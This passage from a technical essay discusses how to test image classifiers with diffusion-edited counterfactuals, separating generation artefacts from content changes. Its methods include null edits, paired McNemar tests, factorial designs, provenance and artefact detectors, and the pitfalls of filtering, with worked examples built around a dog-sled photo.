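A null edit (s = 0) adds no new content, so it measures artefact damage(0). A harmless reconstruction is evidence against artefacts as the cause of a failure only if artefact damage(s) is equally small for the edit under test. Some of the damage may stay the same, because every image goes through the same autoencoder. The null edit includes the autoencoder's effect, but that effect varies with the content of the image.

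Null-text inversion corrects its errors only for the original caption, which is the caption a null edit uses. Scoring a null edit is therefore like testing a classifier on its own training images. A good score suggests that the fitting worked, but it is weak evidence of how well the method handles edits that change the caption.

When the caption contains "schnauzers", the program keeps the old corrections but combines them with a new noise estimate. LANCE's guidance weight of 7.5 amplifies any resulting error.

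Prabhu and colleagues also measured how far each set of pictures was from the originals with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image network computes for two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance was 13.6 for null edits, 51.6 for random edits and 55.4 for targeted edits.

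These figures show that the null edits tested the editor close to the original photographs, while the edits of interest moved the images much further away. By this measure, random edits match targeted ones far better than null edits do. The figures don't measure artefacts alone, because even flawless pictures of schnauzers would differ from pictures of huskies, and FID tends to be higher for smaller sets.

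Null edits also differ from real edits in how they can be filtered. LANCE keeps an edited picture only if its CLIP features changed in roughly the same direction as the caption's. A null edit leaves the caption unchanged, so there is no direction to compare and the same filter can't be applied. The filter may remove badly damaged pictures, or it may favour pictures that changed more than necessary, but either way it affects only the real edits.

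A null edit also can't reveal unrequested changes to content, since these appear only when the editor changes something. The X-ray editor of Kumar and colleagues reconstructed images well, but when asked to remove the signs of an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker. In another case, removing medical devices made the patient look more female. *Causal-Adapter* describes a similar problem with null-text inversion on portraits, where making a man "old" added glasses with one inversion caption but not with another. If a face classifier then fails on the edited portrait, a perfect reconstruction of the young man doesn't show that age, rather than the glasses, caused the failure.

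A null edit is most informative when accuracy drops. Because the edit requests no new content, the drop shows that the pipeline damages images in a way that affects the classifier, though the tester should still check that the reconstruction shows the same scene. If accuracy does not drop, the null edit rules out a large average loss of accuracy from encoding, decoding and successful inversion, but not from changing the image's content in a real edit.

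### Flips that cancel out

Even with null edits, a classifier can be as accurate as it is on the original photographs but give different answers for individual images. In this invented example, a classifier labels 750 photographs and their null edits.

| | Right on null edit | Wrong on null edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 570 | 30 |
| Wrong on original | 30 | 120 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the editor processes the pictures, but 30 pictures are newly wrong and 30 are newly right, so 8% of the answers have flipped. The classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the editor must have caused every flip. Prabhu and colleagues report accuracies but not flips, so the 0.00-point change in ResNet-50's accuracy doesn't show how many answers flipped.

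Flips matter because testers often look for individual failures. In the example, null edits turned 5% of the 600 correct answers into mistakes. If targeted edits disturb the classifier just as much, they will produce about 30 new mistakes even if the classifier has no semantic weakness. A tester who finds 60 new mistakes, picks the most striking one and attributes it to the dog's breed has a substantial chance of being wrong.

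A paired test uses this information. It ignores pictures on which the classifier is right both times or wrong both times, and compares the number of newly wrong answers, b, with the number of newly right ones, c. The usual version is McNemar's test:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the edit makes no difference on average, b and c should be similar, and z should rarely lie outside the range from −2 to 2. With 30 flips in each direction, z is 0, but this means only that there is no net change. The tester should therefore also report the flip rate, (b + c)/n.

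The test is more useful for comparing a tested edit with its null edit. Suppose that, of 750 pictures, the model gets 60 right with the null edit but wrong with the tested edit, and 20 wrong with the null edit but right with the tested edit. Accuracy falls by 5.3 points, and z is 4.5. If the tester treated the pictures as two unrelated sets, the standard error of the drop would be about 2.2 points instead of 1.2, and z would be about 2.5. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by some photographs being harder than others. Several edits of one photograph are not independent, so the tester should count photographs instead of edits or resample whole photographs to estimate the uncertainty.

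Pairing also helps to sort individual failures. If ResNet-50 recognises the sled in the original but misses it after a null edit, the breed isn't needed to explain its failure on the schnauzer version. A failure is a stronger candidate for a semantic weakness if the classifier gets both the original and the null edit right and only the schnauzer version wrong.

Even if the classifier still labels the null edit correctly, the edit may have brought it close to a mistake. Suppose that "dog sled" leads the next label by 3.0 points in the original image and by 1.2 after the null edit, then trails by 0.4 after the breed changes. Comparing the leads shows that the pipeline removed 1.8 points and the breed edit another 1.6, and that neither loss alone would have caused the mistake. The labels alone (right, right and wrong) would make the breed change look like the only cause.

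A measure that ignores the direction of a change can count random fluctuation as sensitivity. Prabhu and colleagues compared types of edit by the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, which was largest for background edits. Absolute changes can't cancel, so this average would be above zero even if the editor only made confidence fluctuate at random. The same average for null edits would show how much of the apparent sensitivity is due to such fluctuation.

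### Controls matched to the size of the edit

Null edits change too little, so a better control should change a picture about as much as the tested edit does. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, October 2026) gives a precise recipe for such a control. It tests whether the internal features of six multimodal models respond to a change of meaning or only to a change of pixels. Each of its 2,084 pairs of nearly identical images comes with a third image that alters the same region by the same amount but is meant to keep the content.

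Their procedure first finds the edited region from the pixels that differ most between the two images. It then applies simple operations to the original there, such as smoothing, a change of contrast or a shift in lighting. Each operation gives a pattern of changes D, which fades out towards the edge of the region. The program scales this pattern to the size of the real edit:

x_control = x + [RMS(x_edit − x) / RMS(D)] · D

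RMS (root mean square) is the square root of the average squared change in pixel brightness within the region. The program discards controls with impossible brightness values and keeps the remaining one that looks most like the original, as measured by LPIPS.

Ru and colleagues did not use these controls to measure classification accuracy, but a tester could. With m(x) for the lead of the correct label on picture x, the control-corrected effect of an edit is:

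[m(x) − m(x_edit)] − [m(x) − m(x_control)] = m(x_control) − m(x_edit)

A positive value means the edit hurts the classifier's performance more than a change of equal size in the same place. For the dog sled, the control might show the same huskies with altered lighting and contrast.

However, changes of equal size may not be equally harmful. A slight darkening of the whole region and a pattern of fine stripes can have the same RMS, yet one may have no effect on a classifier's output while the other changes it greatly. Choosing the control that looks most like the original may also favour the gentlest candidate, which would make the edit's content seem more important than it is. Most importantly, the operations only adjust tone and blur, so the control contains no traces from a decoder or denoiser. It can therefore test whether the amount of change explains a failure, but not whether generation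 artefacts do.

For that purpose, the sham edit has to come from the same generator. The tester could replace the huskies with other huskies, using the same mask, guidance weight and number of steps as for the schnauzers, and check that the pixels change by a similar amount. Several shams with different random noise would show how much the classifier's output varies when the breed stays the same. If the classifier misses the sled in 8 of 20 pictures with new huskies and 9 of 20 with schnauzers, there is little reason to attribute the misses to the breed. If it misses 1 and 15 instead, the breed or something that reliably changes with it is a much better explanation.

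Another option is to make the edit and then undo it, turning the huskies into schnauzers and back into huskies. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the distance between the original and the result as a measure of reversibility:

reversibility = d(x, F(F(x, c, c′), c′, c))

A tester could give the classifier the restored picture, which contains huskies again but has been through two substantial edits. If ResNet-50 recognises the sled in this picture but misses the one with schnauzers, accumulated artefacts are a less likely cause of the miss, unless the second edit repaired the damage from the first. If it misses both, the result is harder to interpret, because two edits may do more damage than one.

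*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter check, which is whether different sequences of edits give the same result. Editing a husky into a poodle and then into a schnauzer should give the same picture as editing it directly into a schnauzer. If ResNet-50 recognises the sled in one picture but not the other, the breed alone can't explain the difference, because both pictures are supposed to show schnauzers.

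## Can the artefact be varied while the content stays the same?

A factorial design can show how much damage the processing used in a null edit does once the content has changed, which the null edit alone can't show. The tester varies the content and the artefact separately and runs the classifier on every combination.

For the dog sled, the tester could mask the huskies, use an inpainting model to replace them with schnauzers, and then paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. The tester could then encode and decode both the original photographs and the edited pictures with the same autoencoder. The accuracies below are invented.

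| | No round trip | Round trip | Cost of the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Edited content | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Cost of the edit | 10 points | 18 points | |

Accuracy falls by 20 points from the untouched photographs to the edited, round-tripped pictures. The edit alone costs 10 points and the round trip alone costs 2. The other 8 points appear only when the two come together, which statisticians call an interaction:

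I = [A(edit) − A(edit, round trip)] − [A(original) − A(original, round trip)] = 10 − 2 = 8

A tester who had only the null result would subtract 2 points and attribute the other 18 to the schnauzers, although 8 of those 18 are lost only when the artefact and the edit are both present. There is no single correct way to divide those 8 points between the two causes, so the tester should report all four accuracies.

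An interaction may arise because the correct label has a smaller lead on edited pictures, even if the autoencoder damages them no more than the originals. Suppose the leads follow a bell curve with the same spread for original and edited content. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% on the originals means the round trip lowered the leads by about 0.11 standard deviations. The same reduction would lower accuracy on the edited pictures from 80% to about 77%, so smaller leads would explain about 3 of the 10 points. The tester can check this by comparing the leads directly.

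Interactions are also hard to measure because they combine the sampling errors of four accuracies. With 200 unrelated pictures in each group, the standard error in this example is about 5 points, so an interaction of 8 points could be due to chance. Using the same photographs in all four groups usually reduces this error.

Even the edited pictures without a round trip contain generated dogs, which carry traces of the generator's denoiser and decoder. The 10-point drop from the edit therefore isn't purely an effect of content.

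### The Inpainting Exchange experiment

Nebioglu and colleagues used a factorial design to find out what provenance detectors react to. Inpainting Exchange is their name for restoring the original pixels outside the mask. Their main test used Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns.

| Picture | Generated content | Processed background | Seam | Share called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
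| Real photograph | No | No | No | 0.01 |
| Photograph after a round trip | No | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| Real foreground on processed background | No | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Inpainting with original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 0.11 |
| Inpainting by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 0.10 |

The round trip alone raised the share of "fake" verdicts from 1% to 91%, although these pictures contained nothing generated. Restoring the original background while keeping the generated content lowered the share from 89% to 11%. This is strong evidence that Corvi2023 reacts mainly to the processed background, and it fits the finding that the round trip causes nearly all of the background's spectral change.

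Corvi2023 classified nearly every picture with a processed background as fake, so replacing the generated content with the real foreground lowered that share by only 1 percentage point. This comparison understates the effect of generated content, which raised the share classified as fake from 1% to about 10% on an untouched background.

The experiment covers six of the eight possible combinations, leaving out pictures with only a seam and pictures with all three factors. RePaint is a different generator, so its result doesn't isolate the seam. These limitations matter little here because the background's effect is around 80 points, but they could matter for a classifier that loses only 5 points.

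Restoring the background might also lower a detector's accuracy by creating an unusual mix of original and generated pixels. To test this, Nebioglu and colleagues ran the detectors on only the background or only the edited region. Corvi2023 was 95% accurate on the background alone with standard inpainting, and 56% accurate after restoration. It was about 75% accurate on the edited region alone in both cases, which is almost guaranteed because restoration doesn't change those pixels. The background result is more informative because it shows that the detector could identify standard inpainting without the edited region.

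Other detectors were less affected. After a round trip alone, C2P-CLIP classified 68% of real photographs as fake and SPAI classified 61% as fake. The background artefact had at least 36 times the effect of the generated content for four of the tested systems, but only about twice the effect for SPAI and B-Free. A tester therefore has to repeat the experiment for each model.

The design can be applied to object classifiers, but the percentages can't, because an object classifier may be unaffected by a trace that a detector relies on. In the dog-sled test, the tester would make the same kinds of picture and count how often ResNet-50 classifies them as "dog sled".

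### Restoring the original pixels

With m as the mask, x as the photograph and x_edit as the editor's output, restoration is a simple combination:

x_restored = m · x_edit + (1 − m) · x

Restoration removes every artefact outside the mask but none inside it, so it works best for small edits. In the benchmark by Nebioglu and colleagues, the median mask covered about 4% of the image. When masks covered less than 5%, restoration lowered the share of edited pictures that B-Free flagged from 95% to 51%. When they covered more than 40%, the share fell only from 100% to 99%. A dog team can fill much of the frame, in which case most of the artefacts would remain.

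Restoration also reverses any unrequested change to the background. If the editor replaced the snow with a forest track, pasting the snow back both removes an artefact and restores a useful cue, and either could raise accuracy. The design in the invented example avoids this problem by putting the restored picture through the autoencoder, so that both versions show the same snow, but the dogs then go through the decoder twice.

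For a global edit such as snowfall or a cartoon style, the mask would cover the whole picture, so there would be no original pixels to restore.

The seam is another limit. Blending it made little difference to the detectors Nebioglu and colleagues tested, but other networks react to such boundaries. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) tested TruFor, a forgery detector, on photographs with replaced backgrounds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, TruFor scored 0.91 at separating subjects pasted onto another photograph from subjects pasted onto a resized copy of their own photograph. It scored only 0.59 at separating generated backgrounds from backgrounds that had been through an autoencoder.

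Uluirmak and Kurban conclude that TruFor had learned to detect the pasted boundary. *DinoLizer* (2025), a paper on locating inpainted regions, similarly reports that TruFor did well when the original background had been spliced back in and much worse when the generator had redrawn it.

A tester can control for the seam by taking the huskies from a round-tripped copy and pasting them into the untouched photograph along the same mask. The resulting picture has a seam and a decoded foreground, but the breed is unchanged. The match is imperfect because schnauzers have a different outline and may leave a more abrupt edge.

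### Processing real and edited images in the same way

A tester can add traces to the photographs instead of removing them from the edited pictures. BG-REAL, the benchmark by Uluirmak and Kurban, takes this approach with 25,624 images based on 2,485 photographs. Each type of edit has a control that goes through similar operations but keeps the same content. For a generated background, the control is the photograph encoded and decoded by the same generator's autoencoder, with the original subject pasted back in. All versions of a photograph have the same file format and JPEG quality.

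B-Free's apparent ability depended on the choice of control. It scored between 0.92 and 1.00 at separating edits made by three generators from untouched photographs, but 0.77 to 0.88 at separating those edits from their round-tripped controls. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the controls made with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and 35% of untouched photographs.

A control can also contain more artefacts than the edit. When the edit only added or removed one background object, B-Free scored 0.11, far below chance. It rated the controls as more likely to be generated than the edited pictures, because the autoencoder left traces across the controls' whole background, while the edit changed only a small region. A tester who used such a control for an object classifier would overestimate how much the artefacts contributed to the classifier's failures.

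File format caused a separate problem in the benchmark's first release, which stored untouched photographs in a lossless format and all the controls as JPEG files. A simple program that used only file properties, such as format and compression, flagged 30% of the photographs and 100% of the controls. Once every version of a photograph had the same encoding, it flagged 89% of the photographs and 90% of the controls. Uluirmak and Kurban conclude that much of the sensitivity to re-encoding in their earlier analysis was due to the difference in file format. In *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution by putting all the images in their 45,546 groups of photographs and edits through the same final processing.

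Another approach is to edit every picture in the comparison, including those that show the reference content. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 48 portraits, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They compared the models' answers only between edited versions, so an artefact common to all ten can't explain a difference between their answers to those versions.

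Their data also suggest why the same processing may damage some images more than others. When models estimated salaries, the gap between male and female versions was 0.112 on the paper's scale for edits that kept the photographed person's gender and 0.148 for edits that changed it. The larger gap may come from a mismatch between the new face and the old body, or from the larger edit leaving more artefacts. Chen and colleagues take the gap that remains when gender is kept as evidence that such a mismatch isn't the main cause of the difference in salary estimates. But the men and women in that comparison come from different photographs, so clothing and setting could contribute to the 0.112 gap.

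*Noise or Signal* (2020) used equal processing to test ordinary classifiers before diffusion editing was common. It cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or at random. Because both groups of images were cut and pasted, an artefact that affects both equally does not contribute to the difference in accuracy. Across ten sets of results, accuracy was 6 to 22 points higher with same-class backgrounds than with random ones. In one set, it was 69.7% against 56.1%.

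These gaps are good evidence that backgrounds influence classifiers. The size of that influence is less certain, because a bird cut from one sky and pasted onto another will usually have a less obvious edge than the same bird pasted into a kitchen. If the classifier reacts to the edge, part of the gap comes from an interaction between content and artefact.

### Blurring, compressing and adding noise

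A tester may try to hide the traces by blurring or compressing the photographs and edited pictures equally, but much of the trace often remains. In tests by Nebioglu and colleagues, the detector Corvi2023's accuracy on standard inpainting fell from 94% to 77% after blurring and to 80% after JPEG compression. The accuracy of another detector, SPAI, rose from 66% to 71% after the same blurring.

Blurring can also remove evidence that the classifier needs. ResNet-50 gave a fifth fewer correct answers when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture of ordinary photographs. If blurring closes the gap between huskies and schnauzers, it may have removed either an artefact in the fur or the schnauzer's wiry coat. The tester should at least check how much the same blur lowers accuracy on the originals. Even if it doesn't, closing the gap shows only that fine detail contributed to it, not whether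 that detail was content or artefact.

A picture with simulated camera noise can't serve as the artefact-free version in a factorial design. Nebioglu and colleagues smoothed inpainted pictures and added simulated noise with realistic statistics. The detector Corvi2023 was still 83% accurate, compared with 55% when the original background was restored. The researchers attribute the difference to details that simulated noise can't reproduce, such as a camera's fixed noise pattern and the blocks left by earlier JPEG compression.

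### Changing the strength of the artefact

If an artefact causes a response, a stronger artefact should usually cause a larger response, a pattern called a dose-response relationship. Nebioglu and colleagues looked for this pattern across four generators by measuring the trace each left in the unedited background.

| Generator | Background trace | Corvi2023's accuracy on standard output | Accuracy with original background restored |
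|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.41 | 95.1% | 54.9% |
| SDXL | 2.18 | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 1.63 | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| RePaint | 0.00 | 54.8% | 54.8% |

Accuracy rose with the strength of the trace (correlation 0.99). The four generators also produce different content, but this is unlikely to explain the rise because accuracy was almost the same for all four once the original background was restored.

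Four generators are too few to establish the shape of the relationship. A straight line through the three latent generators predicts about 74% accuracy with no trace, well above RePaint's 55%. The relationship may be curved, or RePaint may differ in some other way.

RePaint works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, but comparing it with a latent generator may change more than the autoencoder. If ResNet-50 recognises a sled behind RePaint's schnauzers but not behind Stable Diffusion's, the autoencoder may be the reason, or one generator may have drawn better dogs. RePaint's inpainting quality varied, and a pixel-space generator can still leave traces from its denoiser. RePaint also took about nine minutes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with under 30 seconds for larger images from latent models, and it usually needs a separately trained model for each dataset.

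Varying the artefact within a single generator avoids this problem. A tester could mix each picture with its own round-tripped copy:

x_λ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · D(E(x))

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and λ rises from 0 (no round trip) to 1 (a full round trip). The content stays almost the same, while the difference made by the autoencoder grows in proportion to λ. Doing this with both the photographs and the restored edits gives two curves, which in the invented example would fall from 90% to 88% and from 80% to 70%. The points in between would show whether failures build up gradually or start at a certain strength. Two flat curves would make the round trip an unlikely cause of the failures, but would not rule out traces from inversion or the denoiser.

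### Results from ordinary classifiers

Full factorial tests of ordinary object classifiers appear to be rare. ImageNet-E, the benchmark of edited animal photographs by Li and colleagues, comes close because it includes both null edits and edited backgrounds. But it has no pictures of the same new backgrounds without the generator's artefacts, so it can't be used to measure how the artefacts affect a classifier once the background has changed.

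Li and colleagues compared two ways of inserting resized animals into a picture. The Fréchet inception distance was 50.6 with plain pasting and 32.6 when a diffusion model blended the animal in. Diffusion can therefore make edited pictures more similar to photographs overall, even though it adds its own traces. Running a classifier on both versions would show whether the pasted edges or the diffusion traces reduce its accuracy more.

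Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, varied the artefact in both training and testing. They trained classifiers on photographs of people, then measured how many men the classifiers predicted for every woman. For a second test set, they inpainted a random body part in each photograph, using the original caption as the prompt. Both test sets actually had 2.3 men for every woman.

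| Training images | ResNet-50, original test set | ResNet-50, inpainted test set | Swin-T, original test set | Swin-T, inpainted test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Photographs plus inpainted versions with the other gender | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Inpainted people only | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The photographs showed more men than women, so most of the inpainted people in the mixed training set were women. Classifiers trained on that set predicted "woman" far more often when a test picture contained inpainting. When every person in the training set was inpainted, the artefact carried no information about gender, and the predictions barely changed. All the classifiers were tested on the same pictures, so differences in test content can't explain why only those trained on the mixed set shifted so much. The shift occurred because they had learned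 to use the artefact as a cue.

The classifiers trained only on photographs are closer to those in a typical synthetic test. Their ratios fell by 14% and 16%, compared with 59% and 81% for those trained on the mixed set. Inpainting can therefore change the answers of classifiers trained without inpainted images. But this smaller shift may not be due to artefacts, because redrawing a head or a hand can also change how masculine or feminine a person looks.

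## Can artefact-heavy images be filtered out with a detector?

A factorial experiment needs several versions of every picture, which a tester who receives a finished test set may be unable to make. Filtering takes less work because the tester only has to score the existing pictures and discard the bad ones. But pictures can be bad in different ways, and each kind of flaw needs a different filter.

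| Filter | Question it answers | Dog-sled picture it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance detector | Did a generator make or edit this picture? | Any edited picture, however good |
| Artefact detector | Is something visibly malformed? | A schnauzer with five legs |
| Class or edit check | Does the picture still show its label, and did only the requested part change? | Schnauzers without a sled, or on bare ground instead of snow |

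An artefact detector would pass a well-drawn picture of schnauzers without a sled, which a class check would reject, and would flag a five-legged schnauzer in front of a perfect sled, even though that image would pass the class check.

### Why provenance detectors make poor filters

A tester wants to keep generated pictures with harmless artefacts, but a good provenance detector rejects nearly all generated pictures. If it flags 98% of 1,000 test pictures, only 20 remain. With a classifier accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the accuracy measured on those 20 is 9 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects testers look for.

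The tester could instead reject only the pictures with the highest scores. This would help if the score rose with the harm to the classifier, but detectors often respond to traces, such as a processed background, that an object classifier may ignore. A high score doesn't even reliably indicate a visible defect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, had people mark the visible defects in generated images. They then compared the marked regions, A, with the regions B on which two real-versus-fake classifiers based their decisions:

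overlap = area of (A and B) / area of (A or B)

On text-to-image pictures, the overlap was 0.5% for one classifier and 2.7% for the other. It didn't exceed 15% on any type of image. Both classifiers are old, and one of the maps came from a technique that locates evidence only roughly, so newer detectors might do better. People also mark what looks wrong to them, which may not be what harms a classifier.

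The pictures that pass are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 1,000 pictures are split evenly between plain scenes, where a classifier fails on 10%, and cluttered scenes, where it fails on 30%. Suppose also that artefacts cause none of these failures. Autoencoders alter cluttered scenes more, so the detector might pass 10% of the plain pictures and 2% of the cluttered ones. That leaves 50 plain and 10 cluttered pictures, with about 8 failures between them. The failure rate falls from 20% to 13%, and the tester might conclude that artefacts caused a third of the failures.

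If a test set contains pictures from several generators, the filter may also keep mostly pictures from the generator whose output the detector detects least reliably. Those pictures could have just as many artefacts as the ones removed.

### Using the score without discarding pictures

A detector's score can still help if the tester keeps every picture and compares failure rates among pictures with similar scores. In this invented example, an editor replaced the huskies in some photographs with new huskies and in others with schnauzers.

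| Detector score | Failures with huskies | Failures with schnauzers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 points |
| High | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 10 points |
| All pictures | 60 of 400 (15%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 20 points |

Schnauzers appear to raise the failure rate by 20 points, but the difference is only 10 points among pictures with similar detector scores. The other 10 points are there because more of the schnauzer pictures have high scores. Discarding the high-scoring pictures would also give a difference of 10 points, but the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 3.5, and we could not check whether breed has the same effect at high scores.

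With a continuous score, the tester can fit a regression instead of dividing the pictures into bands:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · breed + β₂ · score + β₃ · breed · score

Here p is the probability of a failure, and breed is 0 for huskies and 1 for schnauzers. If the tester shifts the scores so that their average is 0, β₁ measures the effect of breed at an average score. The interaction term, β₃, measures how that effect changes as the score rises. Provenance detectors often give nearly every generated picture a probability close to 1, so the tester should use the raw score before the detector converts it to a probability.

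Adjusting for the detector's score can also hide part of a real semantic weakness. A detector might give schnauzers high scores because their wiry coats contain a lot of fine texture, and that texture might also make the classifier fail. The tester can check for this problem by running the detector and the classifier on real photographs, which contain no generation artefacts. If the classifier also fails more often on photographs with high scores, the score partly measures how difficult the content is.

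The opposite error is also possible, because a detector measures the harmful trace imperfectly, if at all. Images with equal scores can therefore contain different amounts of damage. A flat failure rate across scores suggests that the traces this detector measures aren't causing the failures, but other traces might be.

### How artefact detectors work

Artefact detectors look for visible defects, so in principle they can accept a good generated image. Some classify each pixel as defective or not. Zhang and colleagues trained one of these, PAL4VST, on 10,168 generated images in which people had outlined the defects, taking about a minute per image. They score a whole image by dividing its defective area by its total area.

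Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffDoctor*, trained a network to give each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted map Ĉ and the correct map C, averaged over N images:

loss = (1/N) · Σ ‖Ĉ(x_i) − C(x_i)‖²

They count distorted shapes, unreasonable content such as extra limbs, and watermarks as artefacts, but not defects that take reasoning to find, such as an object floating without support.

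Wang and colleagues found a serious bias in detectors trained on earlier data. Older generators drew hands so badly that most hands in the training images were defective, so a detector trained on these images flagged hands even when they were correct. To reduce the bias, they added to the training data real photographs as examples without defects, about 2,000 difficult generated images labelled by people, and many more labelled by the detector itself. On their test images, a measure of false alarms fell by about two thirds. The same bias could affect a dog-sled test. If a generator usually draws schnauzers badly, a detector trained on its pictures may learn to flag schnauzers even when they are drawn correctly.

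The tester also has to decide from the map whether to keep each image. Wang and colleagues counted an image as defective if any pixel's confidence exceeded 0.5, and this rule flagged 83% of FLUX.1's images for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Filtering by such a rule would leave little of a test set. A tester interested in the sled could count only the defects on or near it, since a malformed tree in the distance is less likely to matter.

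A tester can also ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains a defect. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) improves on a single question by using a separate specialist for each type of defect, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. Each specialist receives the picture, close-ups of each person in it and ten labelled examples that resemble the picture. The examples come in pairs of similar images, one with the defect and one without. Another program rewrites each specialist's instructions and keeps the version that works best on a validation set. The system flags the picture if any specialist finds a defect in any close-up.

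This design needs only a few hundred labelled images per type of defect, so a tester can adapt it to a new generator. But false alarms accumulate across the specialist detectors. If ten of them each wrongly flagged 3% of good images, independently of one another, the system would reject 26% of good images.

### How accurate artefact detectors are

Burgess and colleagues tested their system on five collections of generated pictures of people. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really have a defect, and recall is the share of defective pictures that the system flags. The F1 score combines them:

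F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The system had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 score of 0.82 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the same model directly gave an F1 score of 0.56, mainly because it missed more than half of the defective pictures. DiffDoctor's detector had an F1 score of 0.54, also because of low recall.

The best F1 score is weak evidence that the system works well, because defects are so common in these collections. If two thirds of the pictures are defective, a program that flags every picture scores 0.80. At that defect rate, the system's precision and recall imply that it flags about 59% of the good pictures as well. If half the pictures are defective, it flags 29% of the good ones. In either case, using it as a filter would discard a large share of the good pictures.

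The results were worse for objects and animals, which make up most ImageNet classes. A simpler version of the system, with examples and rewritten instructions, had an F1 score of 0.68 for defective animals and 0.40 for misshapen objects. It scored 0.998 on the separate task of recognising AI-generated images, but that task is the least useful for filtering. These scores come from different collections, so they aren't strictly comparable, though the gap is large.

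Filtering is difficult partly because people don't fully agree on what counts as a defect. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for defective hands in 600 images. The raters' majority vote had an F1 score of 0.70 against the labels supplied with the image collections, which was lower than the best models' scores. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People disagreed more when the defect was small, when the scene was blurred, dark or stylised, and when something partly hid the hand. Robustness tests that use fog, cartoon styles or obstructed objects create the same conditions.

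*SalArt-VQA* shows how differently vision-language models behave when asked whether a picture has an obvious defect. The benchmark used 475 defective generated images and 356 real photographs of similar scenes.

| Model | Defective images flagged | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% |
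| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would remove nearly every image with an obvious defect, but also many good ones. GPT-5.4 would remove almost nothing. Flash Lite has the best balance between catching defects and keeping good images. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The good pictures in this comparison are photographs, but a filter has to recognise good generated pictures. The benchmark also includes 119 generated pictures from before an editor added the defect. For these, the models answered three questions about where a defect was and what it looked like, and the correct answer was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer to all three questions for 96% of the photographs, but for only one of the 119 generated pictures. A filter that works well on photographs may therefore reject many acceptable generated pictures. The wording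 of the questions also matters, because Flash Lite rarely reported defects in photographs until the questions listed possible ones.

A model can also flag a defective image for the wrong reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected nearly all the defective images, but it answered every question about the defect correctly for only 53% of them. A tester who wants to keep images whose defects are far from the object needs a model that can locate defects as well as detect them.

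*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements of 783 edits to photographs. Three people assessed each edit, and a majority found significant artefacts in 38% of the edits. GPT-4o detected these artefacts with a balanced accuracy of 65.7%, and the paper's own method reached 64%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of edits with significant artefacts that a detector catches and the share of other edits that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Most of the other models scored close to 50%.

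Suppose a filter has a 64% success rate on both good and bad edits. Of the 783 edits, about 298 are bad, and the filter removes 191 of them. It also removes 175 of the 485 good ones, more than a third. The share of bad edits falls only from 38% to 26%. An ideal combination of GPT-4o and the researchers' method would reach 86.8%, but it requires knowing which of the two is right about each edit, so a tester can't use it as a filter.

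The method by Yosef and colleagues can also discard artefact-free images when used as a filter for classifier tests. It runs an object-recognition model on the image before and after the edit and reports an artefact if the model's confidence in an object near the edit falls by more than 4%. A new background can lower that confidence without any artefact. The filter would then discard the image because it is harder for a recognition model to classify, which is the effect the tester is trying to measure.

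### Unusual objects that look like defects

A stress test deliberately includes unusual content, which a detector can mistake for artefacts. When Zhang and colleagues ran PAL4VST on real photographs, it marked nothing in most of them, but the regions it did mark included a tattooed arm, watermark text and motion-blurred tennis rackets. A classifier might well have to deal with all of these.

Some definitions of an artefact increase this risk. Burgess and colleagues tested a category called "irrational object interaction". That label can help to find a person whose hand passes through a cup, but it could also cover a plate in the grass or an unfamiliar breed in a sled harness. If the filter removes pictures like either of the last two, the classifier looks better because the remaining test images are more ordinary.

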